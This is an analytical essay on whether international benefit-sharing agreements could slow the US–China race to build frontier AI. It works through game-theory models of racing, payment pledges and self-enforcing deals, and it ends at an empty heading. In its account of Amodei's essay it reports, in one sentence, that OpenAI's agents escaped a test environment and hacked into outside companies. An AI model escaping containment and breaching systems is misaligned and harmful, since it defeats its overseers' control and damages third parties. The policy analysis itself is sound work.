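# International benefit-sharing agreements as a way to slow the race to build frontier AI

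## What benefit-sharing is and how it might slow an AI race

International benefit-sharing is a commitment by those who build the most capable AI systems to share some of their gains with other countries, in the form of money, access to the systems, computing power or technical knowledge. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that some advocates want to speed up economic development, while others want poorer countries to have more control over the technology they use. A narrower argument is that benefit-sharing could slow the AI race. States and companies hurry to build the best AI partly because they expect the winner to keep the gains, so they might have less reason to hurry if they could bind themselves to share.

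Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. In a race to build it, developers or states move faster or take more risk than they would if their rivals faced the same limits. The prize is the advantage in money, security or power that the winner gains over the losers. The leader is the party ahead in capability, and the follower is the party behind it.

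### The race at the end of 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are ahead. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind. In July 2026, Anthropic said Chinese rivals were closing the gap fast through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. It asked for tighter export controls (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Anthropic competes with those rivals, so its account of how they are catching up is hardly neutral.

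The companies believe the commercial prize is enormous. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and speaks of a $30 trillion market. The two governments also have military power at stake.

Many employees of frontier AI companies say that they would like the option of slowing down, but that no one can do it alone. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement; the number later passed 1,300. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and each country is "under intense competitive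 pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatures are evidence that insiders feel this pressure, but they don't measure how strong it is. Still, insiders' views matter because they are the people who would have to slow down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the textbook version of this trap, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Whether AI developers are in that position depends on how much danger they face. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to full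 speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can pace themselves without government intervention. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. An agreement looks most useful in this middle range, since a believable promise could change that expectation.

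Even in this model's pacing outcome, a firm that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader builds up a chosen margin over the safe level and then waits. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Amodei reached a similar limit by a different road. In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

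- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to on its own;
- common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, some of which would need government support to be legal;
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify each other's compliance.

The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), but China is the harder part. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing further could let the Chinese side pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models turns into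 military domination, which also takes factories, energy and supply chains. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Commentators disagree about how much time the American lead provides. Amodei holds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other means of restraining China, a view that Mowshowitz endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland also estimates that one of Amodei's domestic proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before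 a much stronger model may help build its successors, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty.

Beijing has little reason to welcome the American plan as it stands. The September essay called on Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, which doesn't limit either side's AI development. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as short on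 breakthroughs. The American plan would have China slow down and lose access to chips without getting anything in return, and benefit-sharing is one possible way to give it something.

### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, divides what a leader in the AI race could offer others into two broad kinds, based on how much they change the balance of power. Benefit-sharing gives others part of the gains from a technology, with little effect on who holds power. Power-sharing gives them enough technology or control to shift that balance between giver and recipient.

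Suppose the United States lets an ally use one of its best unreleased models over a network. The American developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. The developer also monitors the ally's use and can end it at any time. This arrangement, called hosted access, is a form of benefit-sharing. Giving the ally the same model to use without monitoring would be power-sharing.

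The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry. A payment is the standard example of a benefit, but a large enough payment that the giver could not take back would also shift power. The distinction still matters to anyone drafting an agreement, because the two kinds of sharing probably secure different amounts of restraint, meaning a promise to slow, limit or give up certain AI development. An ally might tighten its controls on weaponised AI in return for hosted access, but a rival that has to give up its own advanced programme is in a different position. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China, which could fear that the United States would break the deal, keep sole control of a powerful technology and leave China with little in return for its sacrifice. Benefits that the giver can switch off do not address that fear. Sharing power might, but the leader would have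 to give up some of the advantage it was racing for.

The essay cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. After the Second World War, the United States gave Western Europe money and modern technology, and gained stronger alliances and new markets. This supports the idea that generosity can benefit the giver, but it gives less support to the harder trade of sharing benefits in return for a rival slowing its AI development, since the Marshall Plan did not pay a rival to stop building something.

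### Three ways sharing could slow a race

How hard a party races depends on the gap between winning and losing, which a promise to share benefits can narrow. In an invented example, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. A developer could raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points by skipping a round of safety tests. Those ten points are worth 10 to the developer, and it counts the added accident risk as a loss of only 6, so it skips the tests. If the winner has to give the loser 30, the gap falls from 100 to 40, the ten points are worth only 4, and the developer runs the tests. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise to give away extreme profits, would narrow the same gap.

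This argument is most convincing for benefits that can be divided, such as profits or new medicines. A share of a rival's revenue would do little to reassure a government that expects the rival's AI-driven drones to defeat its army. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests addressing the security motive directly by sharing technology that mainly helps defenders, such as protection against bioweapons, missile defence and cybersecurity. A state that could count on such protection would have less to fear from coming second, but it would have to trust that the technology works as the leader claims.

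A more direct approach is for the leader to offer followers benefits in exchange for holding back. *Sharing the AI Windfall* sketches a version in which the United States gives competitor states narrow defensive AI models. In exchange, they stop certain high-risk development and promise not to steal the weights of American models. This makes the leader's position more secure, so it can slow down and spend longer on safety work. If Amodei is right that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, then a follower's restraint gives the leader more time.

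The weak point is that the leader may never use that time to slow down, even though the follower has already given up ground. Karpf complains that Amodei, in his essay, wants to slow a race that his own company is currently winning, and this complaint applies with more force between states. A follower that accepts benefits in exchange for restraint would want the same agreement to require restraint from the leader.

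Sharing can also draw other states into a coalition with common safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of "Chips for Peace", Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for a group of states, probably led by the United States, to regulate AI safety at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Members would receive benefits that make up for the burden of the rules. Such a coalition could leave fewer places where developers can escape regulation, and fewer states with a motive to start their own frontier programmes.

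Its effect on the race between the United States and China is less certain. The common rules would bind both powers if China joined, but if it stayed out, the coalition may simply become one side of the race. The same essay suggests offering Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, more protection and money in return for secure supplies and stronger export controls against competitors. That could lengthen the American lead and allow more time for caution, but it would also confirm what the Global Times already says about American motives.

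### How sharing could speed a race up

Much of what a leader might share is also what a follower needs to catch up. The clearest example is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, but training methods and expert staff are others. A follower that receives them can build stronger systems sooner, which shortens the lead and gives the leader less room to slow down. If the follower then breaks the agreement, the leader will have helped a rival advance faster.

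Giving money is safer, but a grant for hospitals still frees part of the recipient's budget for chips. Hosted access lets the developer keep the weights, but the recipient can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation. In July, Anthropic complained that Chinese rivals were catching up this way. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to limit how much ability a competitor could gain from hosted access. The leader could share models one to three generations old, or models that do only one job, and it could restrict how fast they run, though each limit makes the offer less valuable to the recipient.

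Sharing could backfire even if nothing leaked. The invented figures above treat the prize as fixed, but two developers may both grow richer as both advance. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Safety research moves at a speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. In the simplest case the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant once capability has passed the safe level. Two firms that are level at that point then do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together only if

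λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. The model has no payments between firms, but we can consider how sharing would change its terms. If sharing reduced only β, the harm to a firm from its rival's progress, the right-hand side would grow. The danger would then have to be greater before the firms preferred pacing, because each would lose less from the other's progress if both raced. By this measure, sharing helps only if it cuts α, a firm's gain from its own progress, by more than it cuts β. Drafters should therefore consider how much an agreement reduces the winner's gains as well as how much it compensates the loser.

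Sharing nothing also carries risks. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level general AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A long lead that gives the leader time can therefore also give the follower a reason to act early.

### What the recipients supply

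States have long shared the gains from biology under access and benefit-sharing rules, which require anyone who uses a biological material, or data about it, to give something back to those who provided it. For example, a country with an outbreak sends virus samples abroad, a company uses them to make a vaccine, and the country asks for some of the doses. Agreements on plants and other genetic resources follow the same pattern. The providers, often poorer states, hold something the users need and can refuse to hand it over.

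In an AI agreement, most recipients have no equivalent of pathogen samples to withhold. They mainly offer restraint or support for common rules. A country hands over a sample once, and the laboratory that receives it can check what it has. A state that promises not to train a certain kind of model has to keep the promise every day and can withdraw it at any time, and the other side has to try to confirm that no such training is happening. Restraint is also hard to price. A vaccine maker can trace its product to a sample and pay a share of the sales, but no part of an AI company's revenue comes from a model that another country chose not to build.

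Payment for restraint also favours different countries. Paying a state to hold back makes sense only if it could otherwise race, so the largest payments would go to the strongest rivals, and a poor country with no AI programme could offer almost nothing except its support for the rules. Worse, a state might start a frontier programme to be paid for stopping it. Countries that control chips, minerals or energy can bargain without such a programme because, like the provider of a virus sample, they can cut off something AI developers need. The biological agreements are therefore a closer guide to their bargaining position than to that of a rival asked to slow down.

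## Estimating how much sharing the gains would slow a race

No agreement yet rewards an AI developer for slowing down, so nobody can measure how well one would work. The estimates come from game theory. A researcher specifies what each racer wants, works out how fast it would choose to go, and then changes the prize to see how that speed changes. These models cannot predict dates, but they can help identify which terms of an agreement matter and roughly how sharing compares with alternatives such as a limit on development speed.

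### How much worse it is to lose than to win

Much of this work builds on a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the resulting disaster affects everyone.

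Each team values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Lower enmity reduces the risk in this model because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and merging projects.

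Sharing money lowers enmity too. In the invented race, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing, so enmity is 1. If the winner hands over 30, the loser has 30 against the winner's 70, and enmity falls to 1 − 30/70, or about 0.57. If there are two teams and capability varies over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1, the report's formulas show the transfer cutting the risk of disaster from 67% to 46% when both teams know each other's capability. The risk falls from 67% to 58% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 50% to 13% when neither team knows even its own.

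The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, which depends on the assumed range of capability. The model also covers how careful each team is but not how long the race lasts, which is what an agreement to slow down is meant to change.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the calculation by modeling competing AI labs through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research to build up, and in the main case it increases the danger. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of all of them.

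If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps an ordinary business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main case, a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Suppose N labs are level, and one of them considers taking a month longer.

- The month costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff arrives later.
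- The month also lowers its chance of winning. That chance starts at 1/N and falls by about k(N − 1)/N², where k measures how sensitive winning is to the arrival date. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to own, the loss is k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
- In return, the danger falls. If a month's delay by all the labs would cut the total hazard by V, a month's delay by this lab alone cuts it by only V/N.

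The lab accepts the month if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

The hurdle is much lower, just r, for a common rule that slows every lab by the same amount, because no lab loses ground to a rival and together they get the whole reduction in danger.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, k at 0.075 and p at 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 8.25% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 percentage points. Racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, the period lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

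These figures are all scenario inputs or follow from them, and none is an estimate of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the values of r and p, then chose k so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for all the speed that impatience and shared danger cannot explain. Real labs may also hurry because their leaders think the danger is small, and sharing the prize would not change that belief.

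### What sharing does to the hurdle

Gan doesn't study sharing, but the model extends easily. The extension here is this text's own. Suppose the labs agree to divide a fraction s of the prize equally, whoever wins, and the winner keeps the rest. Each lab's expected total stays the same when they are level, but the part that depends on coming first shrinks to 1 − s of what it was. The hurdle becomes

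V ≥ Nr + (1 − s)k(N − 1)p.

| Share of the prize divided equally | Hurdle (% a month) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | 18 | 75% |
| Half | 4.5 | 29.4 | 49% |
| All | 0.75 | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule on speed, for comparison | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |

Dividing half the prize affects the hurdle as much as making the contest half as decisive, and dividing all of it as much as removing the contest. The last two columns come from Gan, who computed both cases.

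Sharing the first half of the prize adds about 11 months and sharing the second half adds about 26, so a modest share has a less than proportional effect. The best common speed limit that delays arrival by no more than 12 months gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe, about the same as sharing half the prize. A negotiator could reasonably ask which of the two is easier to obtain and verify.

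Sharing also does less if finishing first matters more. When Gan doubles k, the labs put all the compute they can into research and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe. Dividing half the prize would then only bring the time back up to 18 months and the probability back down to 75%.

The result depends most on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, and removing the whole contest lowers the probability to about 10%, compared with 4% under a common rule. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, impatience and shared danger are enough to keep the labs at their present pace or faster, and even dividing the entire prize would not slow them. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a fast takeoff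 specifically, so they probably understate the relevant probability, but a government that believes them has little reason to accept a slower pace in return for a share.

Sharing the prize slows the race more when the money goes to rivals than when it goes to outsiders, though rivals are politically the hardest people to give it to. The table assumes that the racers share with each other, whereas benefit-sharing usually means sending money to countries that are not in the race. If the winner gives half of the prize to outsiders, each lab has less to gain from winning but also less to lose in a catastrophe, since it would have given away part of the prize anyway. In the same extension of the model, p then falls from a half to a third and the hurdle is 5.75%, compared with 4.5% when the rivals share among themselves.

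### A prize that is mostly military

Military dominance is harder to divide than profits. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states for a dangerous military technology. It argues that the winner could gain power so suddenly that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as something states can share.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that states could divide only 30% of the prize. Even if they divided all of that part, the hurdle would be

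0.75% + 0.7 × 7.5% = 6.0% a month.

The outcome falls between two other cases in Gan's paper. Labs with a hurdle of about 6.8% take 22 months and have a 66% probability of catastrophe, while labs with a hurdle of 5.0% take 28 months and have a 53% probability. An agreement that shared every divisible gain would therefore lengthen the race by between four and ten months. If it shared only half of them, the hurdle would be 7.1%, and the race would change little.

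Nobody knows the real percentage, but it is probably much higher for an AI company, whose prize is mostly money, than for a defence ministry.

### Publishing findings instead of sharing money

Even if the labs share all of the prize, the hurdle is 0.75%, three times what it is under a common rule. This gap remains because each lab still counts only a third of the danger it creates. Gan shows that the gap could close if every lab published all of its capability findings immediately.

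All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. When one lab does more research, it also brings forward the arrival date and raises the danger for everyone, each by a third as much as the whole industry would. The lab therefore weighs danger against time as a single owner of the whole industry would, and the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%.

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then. A lab that holds some research back has a private reason to speed up that research. Publication also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. This last point matters most for an international agreement, because the contest with China continues as before if only American labs see the findings, while letting Chinese labs see them too gives up the United States' lead, which is power-sharing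 rather than benefit-sharing.

The model also leaves out the speedup labs would get from building on one another's work, which could reverse the result. It assumes that three labs that publish everything advance only as fast as their average effort. In practice, they would stop repeating each other's experiments, and a follower would skip years of trial and error. The calculation also ignores what a terrorist group could do with the published findings, because the catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI.

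Publishing only safety findings is much less risky, but labs that feel safer would go faster, which would undo some of the benefit. Gan finds that if safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% with labs' speed unchanged, but only to 66% after they sped up.

### Pledging the profits in advance

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would make its pledge well before it had any prospect of extreme profits. The obligation works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product:

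| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion, about 10% of those profits. The promise is cheap because the windfall is unlikely. If the company has a 1% chance of earning that much, the promise costs it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

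O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs, although they also hoped that spreading the money internationally would make countries less adversarial. The clause would do little to slow a race. If the $5 trillion were the whole prize and the donated 10% went to the rival labs, the hurdle in the extended model would fall only from 8.25% to about 7.1%. A company would give away as much as 44% only if it earned half of gross world product.

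Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether companies would sign something stronger. They extend the enmity model of Armstrong and colleagues with a pledge that the winner will donate part of the prize to good causes. "Donation enmity" measures how much the firms dislike the money going there, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The pledge narrows the gap between winner and loser. For example, if enmity between two firms is 0.5, donation enmity is 0.4 and the pledge covers half the prize, the firms behave as if their enmity were about 0.31.

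In the main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both firms do better if they pledge the entire prize, as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. If the winner keeps nothing, neither firm has a reason to cut corners on safety, and both value the added safety more than the profits they give up. Firms are more willing to sign when the competition is more dangerous.

A smaller pledge can be enough if the firms sign after they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 and donation enmity is 0.4. A pledge of about 53% makes the leader choose full safety, and the leader prefers this to having no clause. That is still several times the 10% in the example from O'Keefe and colleagues.

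The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so any one of them can block it. Bova and colleagues also assume that the firms can divide the prize, which limits how far their result applies to governments. They describe the clause as credible because firms that learn more about their position during the race rarely want to leave. But the temptation to break the pledge is strongest after the race, when the winner has the money and the losers have no leverage left. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. A company that earned a noticeable share of world output might also be too powerful for a court to make it pay.

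### When fear of disaster is enough

Racers might slow down without any payment if a catastrophe would ruin everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are level with each other can pace themselves once the hazard λ reaches the cutoff given earlier, (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profits rise with its own progress, and β is the rate at which they fall with its rival's. Above a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

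In another extension of the model, sharing profits lowers the upper cutoff but not the lower one. Suppose the firms pool a third of their profits and split the pool equally. While they are level, each gets back what it put in, so the value of pacing together or racing together does not change, and the lower cutoff stays at 0.5. But a firm that falls behind now receives part of the leader's profits. For firms that are nearly level, this reduces both α and β by about 0.5, and the upper cutoff drops from 1.0 to 0.75. Equal pooling would therefore help where restraint is already possible but the firms could also stay stuck in a race, though it would not make restraint possible where the danger is too low to support it.

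Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. If safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can react. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than some limit. Pooling profits should raise that limit, since a secret lead would earn the cheater less. Sharing could therefore make up for some of the weakness in inspection.

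*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant domain) or to pause and develop it with maximum safety. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, much like enmity. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

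Their formulas show how much a smaller winner's advantage could help make a pause stable. For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain about what superintelligence requires, with W = 1, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6. Racing also stays stable until C reaches about 8.9, so between those two values each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If sharing cut W to 0.7, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a pause could hold even if a catastrophe looked only half as bad as it would have to when W = 1.

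Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm as high, and point to open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is weak, because a government can fund a safety institute and still believe that losing to a rival would be worse than a small risk of catastrophe. Two of the paper's authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

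### What the models leave out

Most of the calculations above assume that the winner keeps its promise to share. If rivals think there is only a 50% chance of that, a promise to share the whole prize is worth no more to them than a fully trusted promise to share half, and the hurdle in the extended model is 4.5% instead of 0.75%. If the promise is to share half and rivals give it the same 50% chance, the hurdle is about 6.4%. Making a promise more believable can therefore lower the hurdle as much as making it more generous. Gan discusses the related problem of detecting cheating in a separate paper on verification.

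These models also fix the number of racers, but an agreement could change it. In Gan's main case, the hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs and 8.25% with three. If shared technology helped a third developer reach the frontier, that developer's entry would cancel the benefit of dividing about 43% of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that when the eventual loser also runs dangerous tests, each state's own caution protects it less, and both states become less careful.

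An agreement would also reveal how far along each side is, through inspections or shared models. The papers disagree about whether this is good. Fudenberg and Koh argue that openness supports restraint because cheats get caught sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect depends on how close the rivals are. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn they are close. On balance, openness is safer than secrecy unless small leads decide the race. They use Sputnik to illustrate the danger of openness. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the Soviet launch in 1957, but afterwards the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months.

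The models disagree partly because they treat time differently. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what the other side does, whereas firms in the other model can respond at any moment, which is closer to conditions under an agreement. Openness therefore probably helps more after both sides have promised restraint than before, when learning that the race is close may just make them hurry.

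Finally, Gan's model assumes identical labs, but the United States and China differ. A leader and a follower need different things from a deal, as Stafford and Trager assume in *The IAEA Solution*, where a follower gives up one technology in exchange for others. The formulas from Roussel and colleagues illustrate the difference. Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states behave alike, and W = 1. The leader is willing to join a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.4, but the follower holds out until C reaches 2.8, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold to about 1.7. In this model, the follower is the one that needs persuading, and sharing the gains has most of its effect on the follower's decision.

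## Finding terms that both leader and follower would keep

No court can make the United States or China honour an AI agreement, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side would lose more than it gained by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022, describes a bargain of this kind, in which the follower stops trying to win the race and the leader keeps supplying it with knowledge. The bargain resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

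### The bargain, move by move

Stafford and Trager start with two states that have each built up a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries. The leader has more of them. Each period then runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research produces a discovery with probability m. It can also cause an accident that hurts both states, and h is the average harm per period that one state's research does to each of them.
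2. A discovery that pushes the frontier forward has probability q of being a decisive breakthrough. Neither state knows in advance how far away the breakthrough is. The state that gets there first gains x in every later period, and the other loses y.
3. If neither state has reached the breakthrough, the one that is ahead decides how much knowledge to hand over. It has already tested what it shares, so the recipient can use it without causing new accidents.

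Discoveries also have everyday value, for example in better products or military logistics. Each discovery is worth b per period, which the states split equally if both have it. If only the leader has it, the leader gets all of b, so it loses b/2 per period by handing the discovery over.

Under the deal, the follower does no research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it keeps that one and gives the follower an older one. This keeps the gap between them the same. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the follower does any research, both return to racing permanently.

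The leader gains certainty that it will win, and the follower gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

However, the deal does little to slow frontier research. The leader researches at full speed throughout, and while the follower is behind, only the leader's discoveries bring the breakthrough closer. The breakthrough therefore arrives at about the same time as it would in a race. An agreement meant to delay it would need a separate limit on the leader's research.

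### Why a gap of two works and a gap of three does not

Stafford and Trager's main example uses m = 0.4, q = 0.1, h = 0.25, b = 0.9, x = 1 and y = 4. Each state values a payoff 5% less for every period it has to wait, so an income of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 19 today.

They find that both states keep the deal if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the follower breaks the deal, and if it is three or more behind, the leader does. Solving their model with these values gives the size of each side's temptation, in units of one period's research cost:

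| Discoveries the follower is behind | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from breaking the deal | Leader's gain from breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +4.1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | −5.8 | +0.5 |

The leader is most tempted to stop sharing just after it makes a discovery, when it owes the follower an older one. Withholding the older discovery raises the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, a present value of about 8.6, but restarts the race. At a gap of one, the leader would lose 11.7 from racing, because the follower could well overtake it, so it keeps sharing. At a gap of three, it would lose only 8.1, so it stops.

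At a gap of two, the leader prefers the deal by only 0.8, which is less than the cost of one period's research. That leaves very little to trade for a slowdown, unless the leader values going slower.

Lower stakes can make the deal fail. When Stafford and Trager cut y, the penalty for losing the race, from 4 to 1, the follower will let the leader win at any gap. But the leader also fears losing less. At a gap of one, it now loses only 7.4 by restarting the race, so it keeps its discoveries to itself and the states race. With the other values unchanged, a deal at a gap of two requires y to be at least about 3.

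This differs from the earlier models, in which narrowing the gap between winning and losing made racers more careful, because those models did not include a deal that could fail. Here, the leader pays because it is afraid of coming second. A drafter could avoid the problem by compensating the follower only if it has kept the deal, which would reduce the follower's loss without reducing the leader's fear of losing. But, as with the Windfall Clause, the leader would owe the payment only after it had won.

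### When a long lead is enough

In this model, whether a race ends by itself once one side is far enough ahead depends on the everyday value of research. A follower with no hope of winning still gains b/2 per period from each discovery it makes. In the example, a period of research is worth 0.4 × 19 × b/2, or 3.8b, to such a follower. It costs 1.25, including the harm from the follower's own accidents, so the follower gives up only if b is below about 0.33.

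With everything else as in the example, higher values of b lead to three other outcomes:

- Between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant follower would keep researching, but the leader shares at any gap of two or more to avoid the follower's accidents.
- Between 0.5 and about 1.0, the deal holds only at middling gaps. The example, with b = 0.9, falls here.
- Above about 1.0, no gap works, because each discovery is too valuable for the leader to share.

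The dividing lines depend on the example's other values, especially the discount rate. If the states discount the future by 1% per period instead of 5%, and nothing else changes, the follower races at every gap. A discovery's later benefits count for more, so doing its own research becomes worthwhile. Stafford and Trager show that a self-enforcing deal can exist, but a negotiator can't use the example to work out how many months of lead are safe.

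Bas and Coe reach almost the opposite conclusion about timing in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a study of deals to stop states from building nuclear weapons. They find that such deals are most likely when a weapons programme is either rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early offer. In their theory, the punishment for breaching a late deal is immediate conflict, whereas Stafford and Trager's states can only go back to racing. If Washington or Beijing were prepared to attack the other's data centres, the nuclear pattern might be the better guide, and a follower might hold out for a more generous deal.

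### Paying in knowledge or in cash

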